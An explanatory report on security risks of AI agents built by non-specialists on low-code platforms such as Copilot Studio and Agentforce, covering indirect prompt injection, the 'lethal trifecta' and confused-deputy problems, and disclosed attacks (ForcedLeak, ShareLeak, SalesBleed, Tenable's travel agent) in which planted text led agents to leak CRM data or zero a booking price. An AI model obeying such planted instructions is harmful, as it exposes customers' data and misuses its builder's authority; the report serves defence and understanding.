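# Safety risks of AI agents built by non-specialists on low-code enterprise platforms

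## What is a low-code agent, and how does a business user build one?

A low-code agent is an AI system that an employee builds from menus, templates and plain-language instructions instead of programming, and that works with the company's data and software. It uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Unlike a chatbot, which answers the person typing, an agent pursues a task by taking steps such as looking up a customer, sending an email or changing a record, and it takes some of these steps without human involvement.

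Low-code platforms, such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio, are the products for building such agents. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio overview* says customers can create agents on it without data scientists or developers. The builder (Microsoft prefers "maker") is the employee who creates the agent, typically someone who knows sales or payroll and has no training in security or machine learning. *Agents that are persistent* (Moore, 2026) gives Microsoft's own example of a builder, an HR specialist with "no prior knowledge of workflows or agent architectures" who describes how the company takes on new employees and leaves the design to the software.

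A builder works with a few parts. A connector is a ready-made link that lets an agent read from or act in another system, such as email or a customer database. A knowledge source is material the agent can search for answers; Microsoft's training module *Introduction* lists websites, files, SharePoint (Microsoft's document store) and Dataverse (its business database). A trigger is the event that starts the agent, such as an incoming email, a submitted form or a scheduled time.

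### What the language model adds

Office staff were automating their work long before language models. Microsoft's Power Platform includes Copilot Studio and tools for business applications, workflow automation, analytics and websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft Power Platform get new agentic and governance capabilities* (2025). The industry calls employees who use such tools "citizen developers". They used to build fairly simple applications from templates and relied on the IT department for anything that needed complex connections between systems, according to TechTarget's *Citizen developers are redefining enterprise AI development*.

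Much of what business users built was workflows, which follow paths that someone set in advance. For example, a company that receives questions about orders by email might have a workflow that searches each subject line for an order number. If it finds one, it fetches the order's status and sends a standard reply; otherwise it forwards the message to a person. If a customer writes that the blue chairs still haven't come and the office moves on Friday, but gives no order number, a person has to deal with the message.

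An agent with the same job receives the whole message. The model can infer that the writer is asking about a delivery, pick the customer look-up from its tools, supply the sender's address as the input, read the result, check the delivery terms and write a reply that fits. The platform runs this process as a loop. It sends the model the builder's instructions, the message and a description of each tool, and the model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool with specific inputs. The platform carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, until the task is finished. Microsoft calls the software that runs the loop a "harness". Its *New and improved* draws the same contrast with older automation, saying that the agent adjusts its path to the goal and the available inputs instead of following a predefined one.

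Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* explains that an agent in Copilot Studio can only choose from actions the builder has defined. A builder can also give the agent a fixed workflow as one of its tools, so that a delicate part of the job always runs the same way. But nobody sets the order of steps or the inputs beforehand, so ten successful test emails are weaker evidence that an agent will handle the eleventh correctly than a test of every branch would be for a small workflow.

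### Why companies want their staff to build

Business users usually build their own agents because they would otherwise have to wait for IT. Sonu Kapoor, a software consultant interviewed by TechTarget, says business teams always had ideas that never reached the top of IT's list, and can now act on them. Hugo Huang of the software company Canonical says conventional development takes so long that the requirements may have changed by the time the software is delivered. The people who do a job also know its exceptions, which a developer would have to learn from them.

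Enthusiasm for low-code agents is much better documented than their benefits. TechTarget's most concrete example comes from Matt Kunkel, whose company LogicGate sells governance software. He says that if a finance team can close its books in one week instead of two, management has the figures a week sooner, but this is an illustration without before-and-after measurements. Demand is easier to show, though use alone does not establish benefit. In *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* (Millward, 2026), Chris Regan, who runs a firm that sells and supports Microsoft products, said that heavy use of agents was coming from "users who we would have never expected in a million years". Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its product for overseeing them, in the six months after the product's launch in May 2026.

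### The main platforms

Copilot Studio lets builders put agents in websites, mobile apps and Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat. Builders can also choose models from more than one developer, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Chat. Agentforce is the equivalent from Salesforce, which sells customer relationship management (CRM) systems, the databases where companies keep customer and sales records. Salesforce also supplies ready-made agents. In *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats*, Rijo (2026) counted seven in September 2026, six of them generally available, covering sales, service, commerce and back-office work.

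ServiceNow, whose software runs IT help desks and other internal services, offers AI agents that work on tickets and requests, and a studio for building new ones. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Workspace Agents in April 2026. Colleagues share these agents inside their company's ChatGPT and can connect them to apps such as Google Drive, SharePoint and Slack. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes four ways to start one: a chat, a Slack message, a schedule or a call from another program. In Zapier Agents, a model controls the connections between web applications that Zapier has long sold for fixed workflows. Atlassian Rovo adds search, chat and agents to Atlassian's products for tracking projects and sharing documents, and staff can also build their own agents.

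All of these differ from a ready-made assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, which has been called "Copilot" since September 2026 (Quickenden, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot Home, Code and Autopilot*). The vendor designs the assistant, and each employee uses it for their own work, normally with their own access to files and mail. A colleague designs a staff-built agent to carry out a business process. Moore (2026), in *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive*, describes such agents as belonging to the organisation and outlasting any one person's role there. This matters for security because the person who starts a staff-built agent is often not the person whose access it uses.

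The two are getting harder to tell apart. Copilot now includes Autopilot, a personal agent with its own identity and memory that, by Millward's account, can watch channels and follow up on threads unprompted. Users in an early-access programme can also build Copilot Studio agents inside Cowork, the part of Copilot that carries out longer tasks. An employee who starts out using an assistant may therefore end up building an agent without opening a product that looks like a development tool.

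### Building an order-enquiry agent

Suppose a sales manager at a furniture wholesaler wants an "order-enquiry agent" to answer customers' questions about their orders. Customers write to a shared mailbox that several people take turns reading. The agent should start when a new email arrives, look up the sender in the CRM and reply.

An agent like this is an ordinary thing to want. Microsoft (2024) introduced event-driven agents with a similar example, in which an email arrives and the agent looks up the sender's details and earlier messages. Microsoft's beginners' workshop *Make your agent autonomous in Copilot Studio* teaches participants to trigger an agent from an Outlook inbox, and Devaney's *Copilot Studio* walks readers through an agent that answers a car dealer's sales email.

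The manager opens Copilot Studio and describes the agent in plain language. It should answer questions about order status and delivery, be friendly, look up the sender's orders, and never discuss another customer. (ChatGPT's builder works in much the same way and turns the description into a draft plan for review.) The instruction never to discuss another customer is only text that the model takes into account, not an access rule, so the agent can still open other customers' records.

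Next, the manager connects the agent to data by linking the sales team's SharePoint folder, because it contains the delivery terms. The folder also contains the discount schedule and some frank notes on slow payers. Linking the whole folder is quicker than picking out one file and looks like a choice about convenience, but it also determines what information the agent could include in a reply to a customer.

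The agent needs two connectors, one to search the CRM and one to send email. Searching only reads data, while sending email is a write action, as is editing or deleting a record. In OpenAI's Workspace Agents, write actions default to "Always ask", so a person must approve each one during the run. Depending on the app, the builder may be able to change this to "Never ask". A manager who wants the agent to answer mail overnight has a good business reason to remove this safeguard, because otherwise every reply waits until morning. OpenAI also lets builders constrain a connector, for instance by allowing email only to addresses at one domain. That suits an internal agent better than one that has to answer customers at any address. Constraints also don't filter what a connector returns. An agent that may not search for the word "confidential" can still receive an email containing it through another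 search that is permitted.

For each tool, the builder also decides which input fields to set and which to leave to the model. By default, the model fills them all in, including the recipient of an email. Microsoft advises builders to describe the fields clearly and to set any value that never changes themselves. It lists this advice among tips for making agents more reliable, but the advice matters as much for security, because the model cannot get a field wrong if the builder has already filled it in.

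The manager then adds a trigger. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* describes four steps: selecting "Add trigger" on the agent's overview page, choosing the event, signing in if necessary, and setting the conditions. The manager chooses the arrival of an email in a shared mailbox and leaves the conditions open, because nobody could list the addresses new customers will write from. Anyone who knows the mailbox's address can therefore start the agent by emailing it.

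When an email triggers an agent, the sender can supply part of what the agent reads. The trigger sends the agent a message, called the "payload", which contains information about the event and can also contain instructions. Microsoft's statement that "agents only act based on their author's design and instructions" is right about which tools the agent has, but it overstates the builder's control over how the model will use them, because a stranger's words now reach the model alongside the builder's. This makes prompt injection possible, in which a model treats text as instructions even though it came from someone with no right to give any.

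The sign-in looks like any other login box, but it may be the most consequential step. According to Microsoft's documentation as of May 2026, event triggers could run only on the builder's credentials, so the agent reaches other systems as the person who built it. For the agent to run unattended, every action that needs a login also had to use those credentials, because without a working login the agent stops and asks the user for one, and no user is there to respond. The order-enquiry agent therefore searches the CRM as the sales manager, who can open every customer's record, although each enquiry concerns one customer.

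Platforms have begun to offer alternatives to the builder's personal login. Kiser's *Power Platform 2026 Release Wave 1* reviews a release plan that includes triggers that run on the end user's credentials, which is little help when the user is a customer with no account at the company. In October 2026 Microsoft announced accounts for the agents themselves. An agent of a supported type can now have its own Microsoft 365 account and a place in the organisation chart. Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?* (2026) remarks that where makers see a digital teammate, "admins see a new actor" whose access somebody must govern. In ChatGPT the builder chooses, for each app, between the account of whoever runs the agent and a shared connection that the agent owns. For shared connections OpenAI recommends a service account, which belongs to no individual, and advises against a personal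 account unless the builder understands the risks. A sales manager probably has no service account and would have to ask IT for one, but already has a personal login.

Before publishing, the manager tests the agent by sending an email to the mailbox, selecting that event from a list and following on a map which tools the agent calls. The test emails are likely to be polite questions about real orders. When the manager goes to publish the agent, Copilot Studio displays a warning that the agent uses its author's credentials and may let others reach data they should not see. This is the only on-screen security warning in the sequence Microsoft describes, and it appears when the agent already works and the manager is one click from publishing it.

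The manager also decides who else may use the agent, and offers it to the sales team in Teams. A temporary worker with no CRM login could then ask about a customer and get an answer that the agent retrieves using the manager's access. In ChatGPT, a builder can keep an agent private, share it with anyone in the organisation who has the link, or list it in the company directory. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) lists publishing with shared connections as a separate permission, which administrators can withhold from builders. Once published, the order-enquiry agent responds to every email that reaches the mailbox, whoever sent it.

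## Why can a stranger's message redirect an agent?

Someone who emails the order-enquiry agent about a late delivery may also include instructions for it to do something the sales manager never intended. The agent may follow them, because a language model cannot reliably identify who is entitled to instruct it.

A stranger can redirect an agent without ever talking to the model, by leaving text in something the agent will later read, such as an email, a document or a web page. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi et al., 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Earlier work had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Once applications began to fetch emails and web pages for the model, an outsider could influence somebody else's system without an account on it.

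### One stream of text

The manager's instructions, the customer's email and the results of tool calls deserve very different degrees of trust. But the model receives them all as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) notes that the same network layers process them all, with no hard boundary between instructions and data.

Developers use markers in the text to show where the builder's instructions end and a tool's output begins, and they train models to give some parts more authority than others. But these labels work only as well as the model has learned to follow them. An operating system blocks access to a locked file however the request is worded, whereas a label is only one of many influences on the model's output. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes labels and written warnings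 as useful engineering practice but not a security boundary.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much the labels affect models. They put identical passages under different labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. They then gave the models text that was written like a user's message but labelled as tool output. In three of the models, the classifier put the probability that this was user text at between 79% and 88%, so the style had largely overridden the label. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion of this kind to 70% where it found the most. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with models inferring who is speaking largely from the style of the text, which an attacker controls.

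A successful attack on the order-enquiry agent would run through the same loop as an honest enquiry. When the email arrives, the platform adds it to the text. If the model treats the planted passage as an instruction to collect other customers' details, it returns a request to search the CRM more widely than the enquiry needs. The platform runs the search, because the agent has that tool, and adds the records to the text. The model then returns a request to send an email, with the recipient and contents filled in, and the platform sends it. Security researchers would call this a zero-click attack because nobody at the company has clicked on or approved anything.

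An injection that reaches the inbox may still fail. The model may ignore the planted text, or summarise it as an odd thing for a customer to write, and it may respond differently to the same email on another day. Newer models are much harder to redirect, as Willison (2026) acknowledges, but there is no guarantee that they will resist. The manager's instruction never to discuss another customer also makes the attack less likely to succeed, but the model has to weigh that instruction against the attacker's text.

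### Why the cure for SQL injection does not transfer

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 and named it after SQL injection, an older flaw with a similar cause. Programs use SQL to send commands to databases. Suppose a website lets visitors look up an order by number and builds the command by pasting whatever they type into a line of SQL. A visitor who types SQL where the number should go can change the command and may be able to read or alter records that the programmer never meant to expose.

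Programmers have a dependable remedy, called a parameterised query or prepared statement. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it, and sends the visitor's text separately as the value for that gap. Because the command is already fixed, the database can only compare the value with the order numbers it holds. Whatever the visitor types, the worst result is a search that finds nothing.

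A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained the problem in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database engine handles commands and values differently, but a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Training a model to favour instructions over data, or marking the data more clearly, does not create that separation inside the model. David C therefore considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous, because it encourages security staff to expect a similar cure, and thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have one.

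An agent also has to understand and respond to a customer's email, whereas a database can search for an order number without understanding it. If a customer writes that the chairs should go to the new office instead, that has to affect what the agent does. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that agents often need to take up new instructions in the middle of a task, so even a perfect method for spotting instructions inside data would not settle which ones to follow. Builders can make this worse without noticing. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, use the word "mis-authorization" for a user's instructions that accidentally permit an agent to follow directions in the material it reads. A sales manager who tells the agent to do whatever the customer asks comes close to doing this.

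It may still be possible to build a model that keeps instructions and data apart. Researchers are working on designs in which outside text could inform a model without changing its goals or permissions. Until one works reliably, the firmest separation comes from ordinary software outside the model that limits what the agent's tools will do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats any program it runs, and enforcing the rules outside it.

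### Three conditions for a leak

An agent is open to data theft through injected text only when three conditions hold together: it has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker could have written, and it can communicate with the outside world. Willison (2025) set out these conditions in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, and builders can check them without knowing how models work.

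The order-enquiry agent reads outsiders' content whenever an email arrives. Limiting the trigger to known customers would help, but a known customer can also be dishonest or have a hijacked mail account. If the company's website has a contact form that saves enquiries to the CRM, a stranger's message may also be stored in a customer record until the agent retrieves it during a different enquiry.

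The agent can access more sensitive data than its job requires, because it has the manager's view of the CRM and the whole SharePoint folder.

The agent can send data out by email. The manager could have the platform restrict replies to whoever wrote in, which would stop the agent from sending data to a third party. This would not stop an attack in which the attacker is the person who wrote in, because the ordinary reply would carry the stolen data. Other agents can leak data in less obvious ways. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, including one that only loads an image or offers the user a link to click, because the web address itself can contain data. When researchers reported such leaks in finished AI products, vendors usually blocked the route the data had taken. Willison warns that people who combine tools themselves, as low-code builders do, cannot count on a vendor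 to do this.

Removing any one of the conditions stops the theft but makes the agent less useful to the business. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes the options for an email assistant, and they also apply to the furniture wholesaler. The agent could read mail only from trusted senders, which would shut out new customers. It could work without private data, but then it could explain the delivery terms and not tell customers where their chairs were. Or a person could check each message before it goes out, which would make customers who write in the evening wait until morning for a reply.

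### Harm without a leak

Willison's three conditions cover only data theft. Suppose the manager later removes the agent's ability to send email but lets it change delivery addresses in the CRM, because customers often ask for this. The agent can no longer leak data by email, but a stranger's message could still make it redirect another customer's furniture, and the company might not find out until that customer asks where the order is.

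Meta's version of the rule covers this case by widening the last condition to include changing anything as well as communicating externally. Under it, an agent should have no more than two of the three properties in one session unless a person supervises it. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the change but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", because an agent that reads strangers' text and can change records may do damage even if it sees nothing private. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that under the rule, access to any system that matters is sensitive, whether or not the data is private, so an agent without sensitive access could change only unimportant things. Meta still replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

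Under Ayzenberg's reading, the address-changing agent has all three properties, because a CRM that controls deliveries is clearly an important system. A builder who is told only about "private data" could easily conclude that the agent has just two.

An agent that cannot send or change anything can still do harm. Greshake and colleagues listed manipulated summaries among the threats they identified, along with fraud, the spread of malicious links and disruption of the service. If the order-enquiry agent only summarised incoming mail for the sales team, a planted passage could make it misreport what a customer had agreed to, and an employee might act on the summary with full authority. An agent that can send email but has no access to company data could still send fraudulent messages from the company's address.

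Keeping out strangers' text doesn't prevent the model's own errors. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026) observe in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that once a model can act, an invented fact can cause a concrete failure instead of just a wrong sentence. For example, an agent that confuses two customers with similar names can send one the other's invoice.

### The confused deputy

The sender of a malicious email has no login to the wholesaler's CRM but can get the agent to use the manager's authority on the sender's behalf. Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy, and the problem is much older than language models.

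*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. One user learned the billing file's name and told the compiler to write the debugging notes to that file. The operating system checked that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

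The user had no right to access the billing file, but nobody had broken in, and the permission check had worked as designed. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from both the company and the user and had no way to indicate which it was using for a given file.

The order-enquiry agent is in a similar position. When it searches for another customer's records, the CRM allows the search because the sales manager may see them. The mail system lets it send email because the manager's account may do so. The logs show a sales manager's account looking up customers and emailing people, as it does every working day. They may well record which account acted and what it opened, but not that a sentence in a stranger's email prompted the search. McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, adds that the user whose privileges the agent is using never sees the attack.

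An attack sometimes leaves unusual traces. A burst of searches in the middle of the night or a long reply to an unknown address may stand out, and the original email may still be in the mailbox. David C recommends logging enough to spot such signs, possibly everything the model reads and writes, and watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries. But someone has to know how the agent normally behaves, and a sales manager who built it to save time is unlikely to read its logs.

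Hardy's compiler was also easier to repair. Its programmers knew that it should write the statistics with the company's authority and the debugging notes with the user's, so they could make it specify which authority it was using for each. An agent's model composes each request from all the text it has been given, and no one can reliably tell whether the request came from the manager's words or the stranger's. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason, and advises organisations to plan for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For the order-enquiry agent, that means planning for a stranger who can see everything the manager can see in the CRM and use a company email account.

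David C also repeats a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model reading text from some party should have only that party's privileges. Under this rule, an agent answering a customer's email could look up only that customer's orders. The CRM would then block any request for other records, even if a planted instruction led the model to make one.

### Why business agents meet the conditions by design

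Companies set up contact forms, support tickets and shared mailboxes to receive text from strangers, so an attacker can send messages through them without first breaking into internal systems. Agents also save the most work in these channels, because staff spend hours reading the messages, looking things up and writing back. A manager who automates this job gives the agent outsiders' text, access to company data and a way to reply.

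The same holds for other departments. A recruitment agent reads CVs from strangers, compares them with internal hiring criteria and writes to candidates. A help-desk agent reads tickets, searches internal documents and answers or resets something. McKerchar says agents in businesses often meet all three conditions. He gives no count, and Sophos sells security products, but the claim follows fairly directly from the work these agents do.

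A builder is also unlikely to notice the combination forming, because the manager adds the mailbox trigger, the CRM search and the email connector one at a time, on separate screens, and has a sensible reason for each. Meta advises against running an agent that needs all three properties without supervision. It concedes that some of the most wanted uses, such as background processes where a human check would get in the way, are hard to fit within its rule. An agent that answers customers' emails overnight is one such use.

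## What data leaks have researchers demonstrated?

Between early 2025 and September 2026, security researchers found at least six ways to make agents on Copilot Studio or Agentforce pass company data to outsiders or change records for them. Researchers usually attack a test agent, report the result privately to the vendor and publish after a fix. The four firms behind these findings (Zenity, Noma Security, Tenable and Capsule Security) all sell security products, and alarming results help their sales. But vendors rarely fix a flaw, or pay for a report of one, without first confirming it, so a fix is fairly good evidence that an attack worked.

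### An inbox open to everyone

Microsoft's official YouTube channel features a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey built in Copilot Studio. Researchers at Zenity suspected that its design was unsafe, so they built a simplified replica and attacked that. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes what they extracted from the replica. Because they did not attack McKinsey's own agent, their results are not evidence of a leak at McKinsey.

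The replica did much the same work as the furniture wholesaler's order-enquiry agent. Whenever an email reached its inbox, it looked up any customer details the message lacked and forwarded the request to the right representative. It had a file showing which employee handled each account and a tool for retrieving records from Salesforce. McKinsey's original drew on several customer databases, which Zenity replaced with Salesforce alone.

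The researchers wrote to the agent as strangers. They first got it to email them the names of its knowledge sources and tools, so they could make later instructions more specific. Another email made the agent send them the whole account file, and a third made it search Salesforce and send them the results. Nobody on the receiving side clicked on or approved anything.

The CRM email in Zenity's demonstration contained dozens of records, as many as would fit, which doesn't support Zenity's description of exfiltrating "the company's entire CRM". The replica's file had about ten rows, and Zenity estimates that one email could carry about 100 rows of a larger file. An attacker could presumably get more by sending more emails, but each one would be another chance for someone to notice.

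Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 13 March and issued a fix on 24 April. Four days later it rated the flaw critical and paid Zenity an $8,000 bounty. Microsoft did not explain the fix, but Zenity's tests suggested that it was mainly a classifier that blocks text resembling an attack before it reaches the agent. The original emails no longer worked, but the researchers warned that injection was still possible because an attacker can phrase the same instruction in many other ways.

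Zenity recommends listing the exact addresses that may trigger an agent. Restricting whom the agent can email would also have helped, with less disruption to the business. An agent that only forwards requests to colleagues does not need to email outsiders. If its builder had limited it to a fixed list of recipients, it could not have emailed the data to an outsider, however the attacker worded the message.

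### An expired domain on a trusted list

Outside text can also reach an agent through a company's own database. Web-to-Lead, a standard Salesforce feature, puts an enquiry form on a company's website and saves each submission in its customer database as a "lead", or potential customer. Noma Security found that a stranger could use this form to plant instructions for Agentforce, and named the attack ForcedLeak. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack affected any organisation using Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on, and that it scored 9.4 out of 10 for severity on the CVSS scale.

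ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) explains that the planted text took effect during ordinary sales support, when an employee asked about a new lead and the agent read the record to answer. The text came in through a form field that accepts up to 42,000 characters, or roughly 7,000 words, though a genuine enquiry seldom needs more than a few hundred words. Because the text was already in the company's own CRM when the agent read it, limiting the agent to internal data would not have reduced the exposure.

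To guard against data leaks, Salesforce kept a list of the outside domains its pages were allowed to contact. One domain on the list had expired, and Noma's researchers bought it for five dollars, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Salesforce's pages could still contact that domain, so CRM data could be sent to the researchers. Varonis, another security company, notes that a leak to an approved domain would not set off alerts about outbound data.

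The filter worked as designed, but nobody had kept its list of allowed domains up to date, a lapse that had nothing to do with AI. If Salesforce had renewed the domain, the planted text could still have redirected the agent, but the attacker could not have used that domain to receive the data.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. By 8 September Salesforce had recovered the domain and begun enforcing "Trusted URLs", a list of approved web addresses, for Agentforce's output. Noma published its findings on 25 September. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* presents ForcedLeak as a possible attack, not an actual theft from a customer. The article also mentions that Noma had recently raised $100 million for its agent security platform.

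Salesforce told Hackread that its patches prevent agents' output "from being sent to untrusted URLs", and that prompt injection remains "a complex and evolving area". The patches restrict where output can go, but Salesforce did not promise there that an agent will ignore instructions in a lead. Varonis drew the same distinction, commenting that structural fixes to how agents process context "remain elusive". Noma also advised customers to search their existing leads for unusual submissions, a sensible precaution because patching the link filter does not remove text already planted in the CRM.

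### A free holiday

In Tenable's test, the attacker was the customer in the chat, so the attack needed no hidden text. Tenable's researchers built a travel-booking agent in Copilot Studio and stored bookings with invented names and card numbers in SharePoint. The agent could create, retrieve and change reservations, and answer questions about extras such as spa days from a price list. SecurityBrief UK reports that the agent was explicitly instructed to verify a customer's identity before sharing any information or changing a booking.

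In Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), researchers first used an injected instruction to make an AI booking agent list its tools, which it had refused to do when they simply asked. They then needed only a plain request to get other people's bookings. The builders had given the agent an action that retrieves a single record, expecting each customer to see only one reservation. When the researchers asked about several reservation numbers, the agent ran the action several times and returned the card details from all of them.

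The builders had read the action's name as a limit on what a customer could see, but it described how many records the action fetched at a time. Nothing in the set-up linked a reservation to the person asking for it. The only barrier was the written instruction to verify identity, which the agent did not follow. A business user could easily make the same mistake, since an action that gets one item sounds like the cautious choice.

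The researchers then made the agent change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0. The builders had let customers edit their bookings so they could move a date or add a traveller, but the permission covered every field in the record, including the price. Storing prices where the agent could read but not edit them would have been safer.

Tenable's results depend partly on its researchers' own choices. They put card numbers into the SharePoint data themselves, and it is unclear how many companies would do that. They also changed a figure in a record, but this does not show that an attacker could have taken a free holiday, because a real company's payment system or an employee might have caught the discrepancy before anyone travelled.

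Tenable published the test on 11 December 2025 with five recommendations, all for the customer. No Microsoft patch accompanied them. The recommendations include identifying which systems each agent can reach, splitting up data stores so that each agent can access less data, and limiting write access to the fields a task needs. Tenable also promotes its own AI monitoring product, but a company could follow most of the advice without buying anything.

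### ShareLeak and PipeLeak

Capsule Security found a flaw in Copilot Studio that resembles ForcedLeak, and named it ShareLeak. An attacker could plant instructions in a SharePoint form's public comment field. When a Copilot Studio agent processed the submission, those instructions could replace the builder's.

Microsoft patched the flaw and listed it as CVE-2026-21520 in the CVE catalogue, the public register of software flaws. MITRE's entry, *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), shows that Microsoft reserved the number on 30 December 2025 and published it on 22 January 2026, so it must have known of the flaw by the end of December. Capsule published its own account in April.

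CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) lists a severity score of 7.5 for a flaw in Copilot Studio. An attacker could view sensitive information without an account, unusual skill or luck, or any action by a victim. The score applies to the product in general, so it cannot reflect what a particular builder has connected. An agent that can search a customer database could leak far more than one that can only look up opening hours, even though both had the same flaw and the same score.

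Copilot Studio is a cloud service that Microsoft updates for all customers at once, so the CVE entry gives no version number for the affected product. This is convenient for builders, who didn't have to install a fix and might never have installed one themselves. But customers can't check a version number to see whether a fix has arrived, so they have to trust Microsoft or repeat the test.

At the same time, Capsule described PipeLeak, a similar flaw in Agentforce. According to Capsule, Salesforce had not assigned it a CVE number or issued a public advisory when Capsule published. A security team that relied on the CVE catalogue would therefore have learned about ShareLeak but not PipeLeak. The evidence for PipeLeak also depends more on the account of the firm that found it than the evidence for ForcedLeak or the attack on Zenity's replica does. Researchers and vendors disagree about whether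 such weaknesses are flaws in the product or result from how the customer configured it.

### SalesBleed

In September 2026 Zenity showed that strangers could still use Salesforce's enquiry form to get data out of Agentforce, through a set of flaws it called SalesBleed. As with ForcedLeak, the attacker submitted a lead containing instructions, which took effect only when an employee asked Agentforce to deal with the lead.

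In Zenity's test environment, the agent could read leads and accounts, which are the records of existing customers. In *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, the security reporter 三村 (2026) lists two ways the data could leave. One was an image whose web address contained the stolen data, so the employee's browser sent the data out when it loaded the image. The other was Slack, which automatically fetches information about a link to show a preview. Neither required the employee to click anything.

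The image should have been blocked by Trusted URLs, a control that Salesforce had begun to enforce after ForcedLeak to block links and images from unapproved addresses. But the control's check mishandled some addresses and let them through. *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Agentforce could show the employee a message saying that security policy had blocked the content when the data had already leaked. An employee who saw that message would reasonably think the safeguard had worked and see no reason to call the security team.

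The researchers took company names, deal sizes and email addresses. They could have requested anything the agent's search tool could reach, which in a typical deployment includes accounts and contacts, according to Zenity's report, quoted in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026). Antipov adds that the agent could access only what the employee using it was allowed to see. If so, the same planted lead would have exposed much less through a junior salesperson than through a sales director.

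The third flaw was a ready-made action that let Agentforce reply in Slack conversations without asking the user first or making clear who had prompted the message. Someone outside the company could therefore have used a planted lead to post a fraudulent link in an internal channel, where colleagues would have seen it as a message from the company's own agent.

The malicious lead also stayed in the CRM after each attempt, so an attack that failed once might succeed later when another employee asked about the same lead. By contrast, an attacker who emails an agent usually has to send another email to try again, which leaves more evidence.

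Zenity reported the flaws on 1 June 2026. Salesforce repaired the address check on 18 August, which closed the direct route for data to leave, and Zenity confirmed the repair the next day. The Slack problems took longer to fix. By 20 August, Slack messages showed who had initiated them, and on 21 September Zenity confirmed that risky Slack actions now required the user's approval by default. Zenity published its findings three days later. 三村 reports that SalesBleed has no CVE number.

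### What the fixes left in place

| Disclosure | Platform | Entry point | Data reached | Way out | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity's replica of a McKinsey agent (2025) | Copilot Studio | Email to an open inbox | Account file of about ten rows; dozens of CRM records | The agent's own email tool | Apparently a filter for attack text |
| ForcedLeak (2025) | Agentforce | Web enquiry form | CRM data | Web address at an expired but trusted domain | Domain recovered; Trusted URLs enforced |
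| Tenable's travel agent (2025) | Copilot Studio | Customer's chat | Invented card details; the price field | The chat reply | No patch; advice on narrowing access |
| ShareLeak (2026) | Copilot Studio | Comment field in a public SharePoint form | Sensitive information the agent could read | To an outsider with no login | Microsoft patch |
| SalesBleed (2026) | Agentforce | Web enquiry form | Company names, deal sizes, email addresses | Image address; Slack link preview | Address check repaired; Slack actions need approval |

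The fixes mostly blocked particular routes for data theft but left in place the three conditions that allow it (private data, outsiders' text and a way to communicate). Agentforce is the clearest example. Salesforce responded to ForcedLeak in September 2025 by restricting the web addresses that agents could send output to. The agents still read whatever strangers typed into the enquiry form and could still search the CRM. A year later, a mistake in the new restriction was enough for Zenity to get data out again.

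Microsoft's filter in Copilot Studio stopped the emails that Zenity had used on its replica in April 2025. Within a year, Capsule had found another way to get an agent to act on an outsider's text, this time through a form. It is not publicly known whether the filter missed Capsule's text or did not check the form.

Closing routes is still worthwhile. A vendor's patch protects every customer, including those whose builders have never heard of prompt injection, and it forces an attacker to find another weakness. Getting past a properly maintained list of addresses is harder than buying a lapsed domain for five dollars. Repeated disclosures don't prove that the platforms are getting worse. More researchers may be looking, and a single successful demonstration can make the news, while failed attempts usually go unreported.

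Salesforce's change to Slack goes further than the other fixes because a person must now approve the message before the agent sends it, however the attacker words the instruction and whatever address the message contains. This safeguard works only if the person reads the message before approving it.

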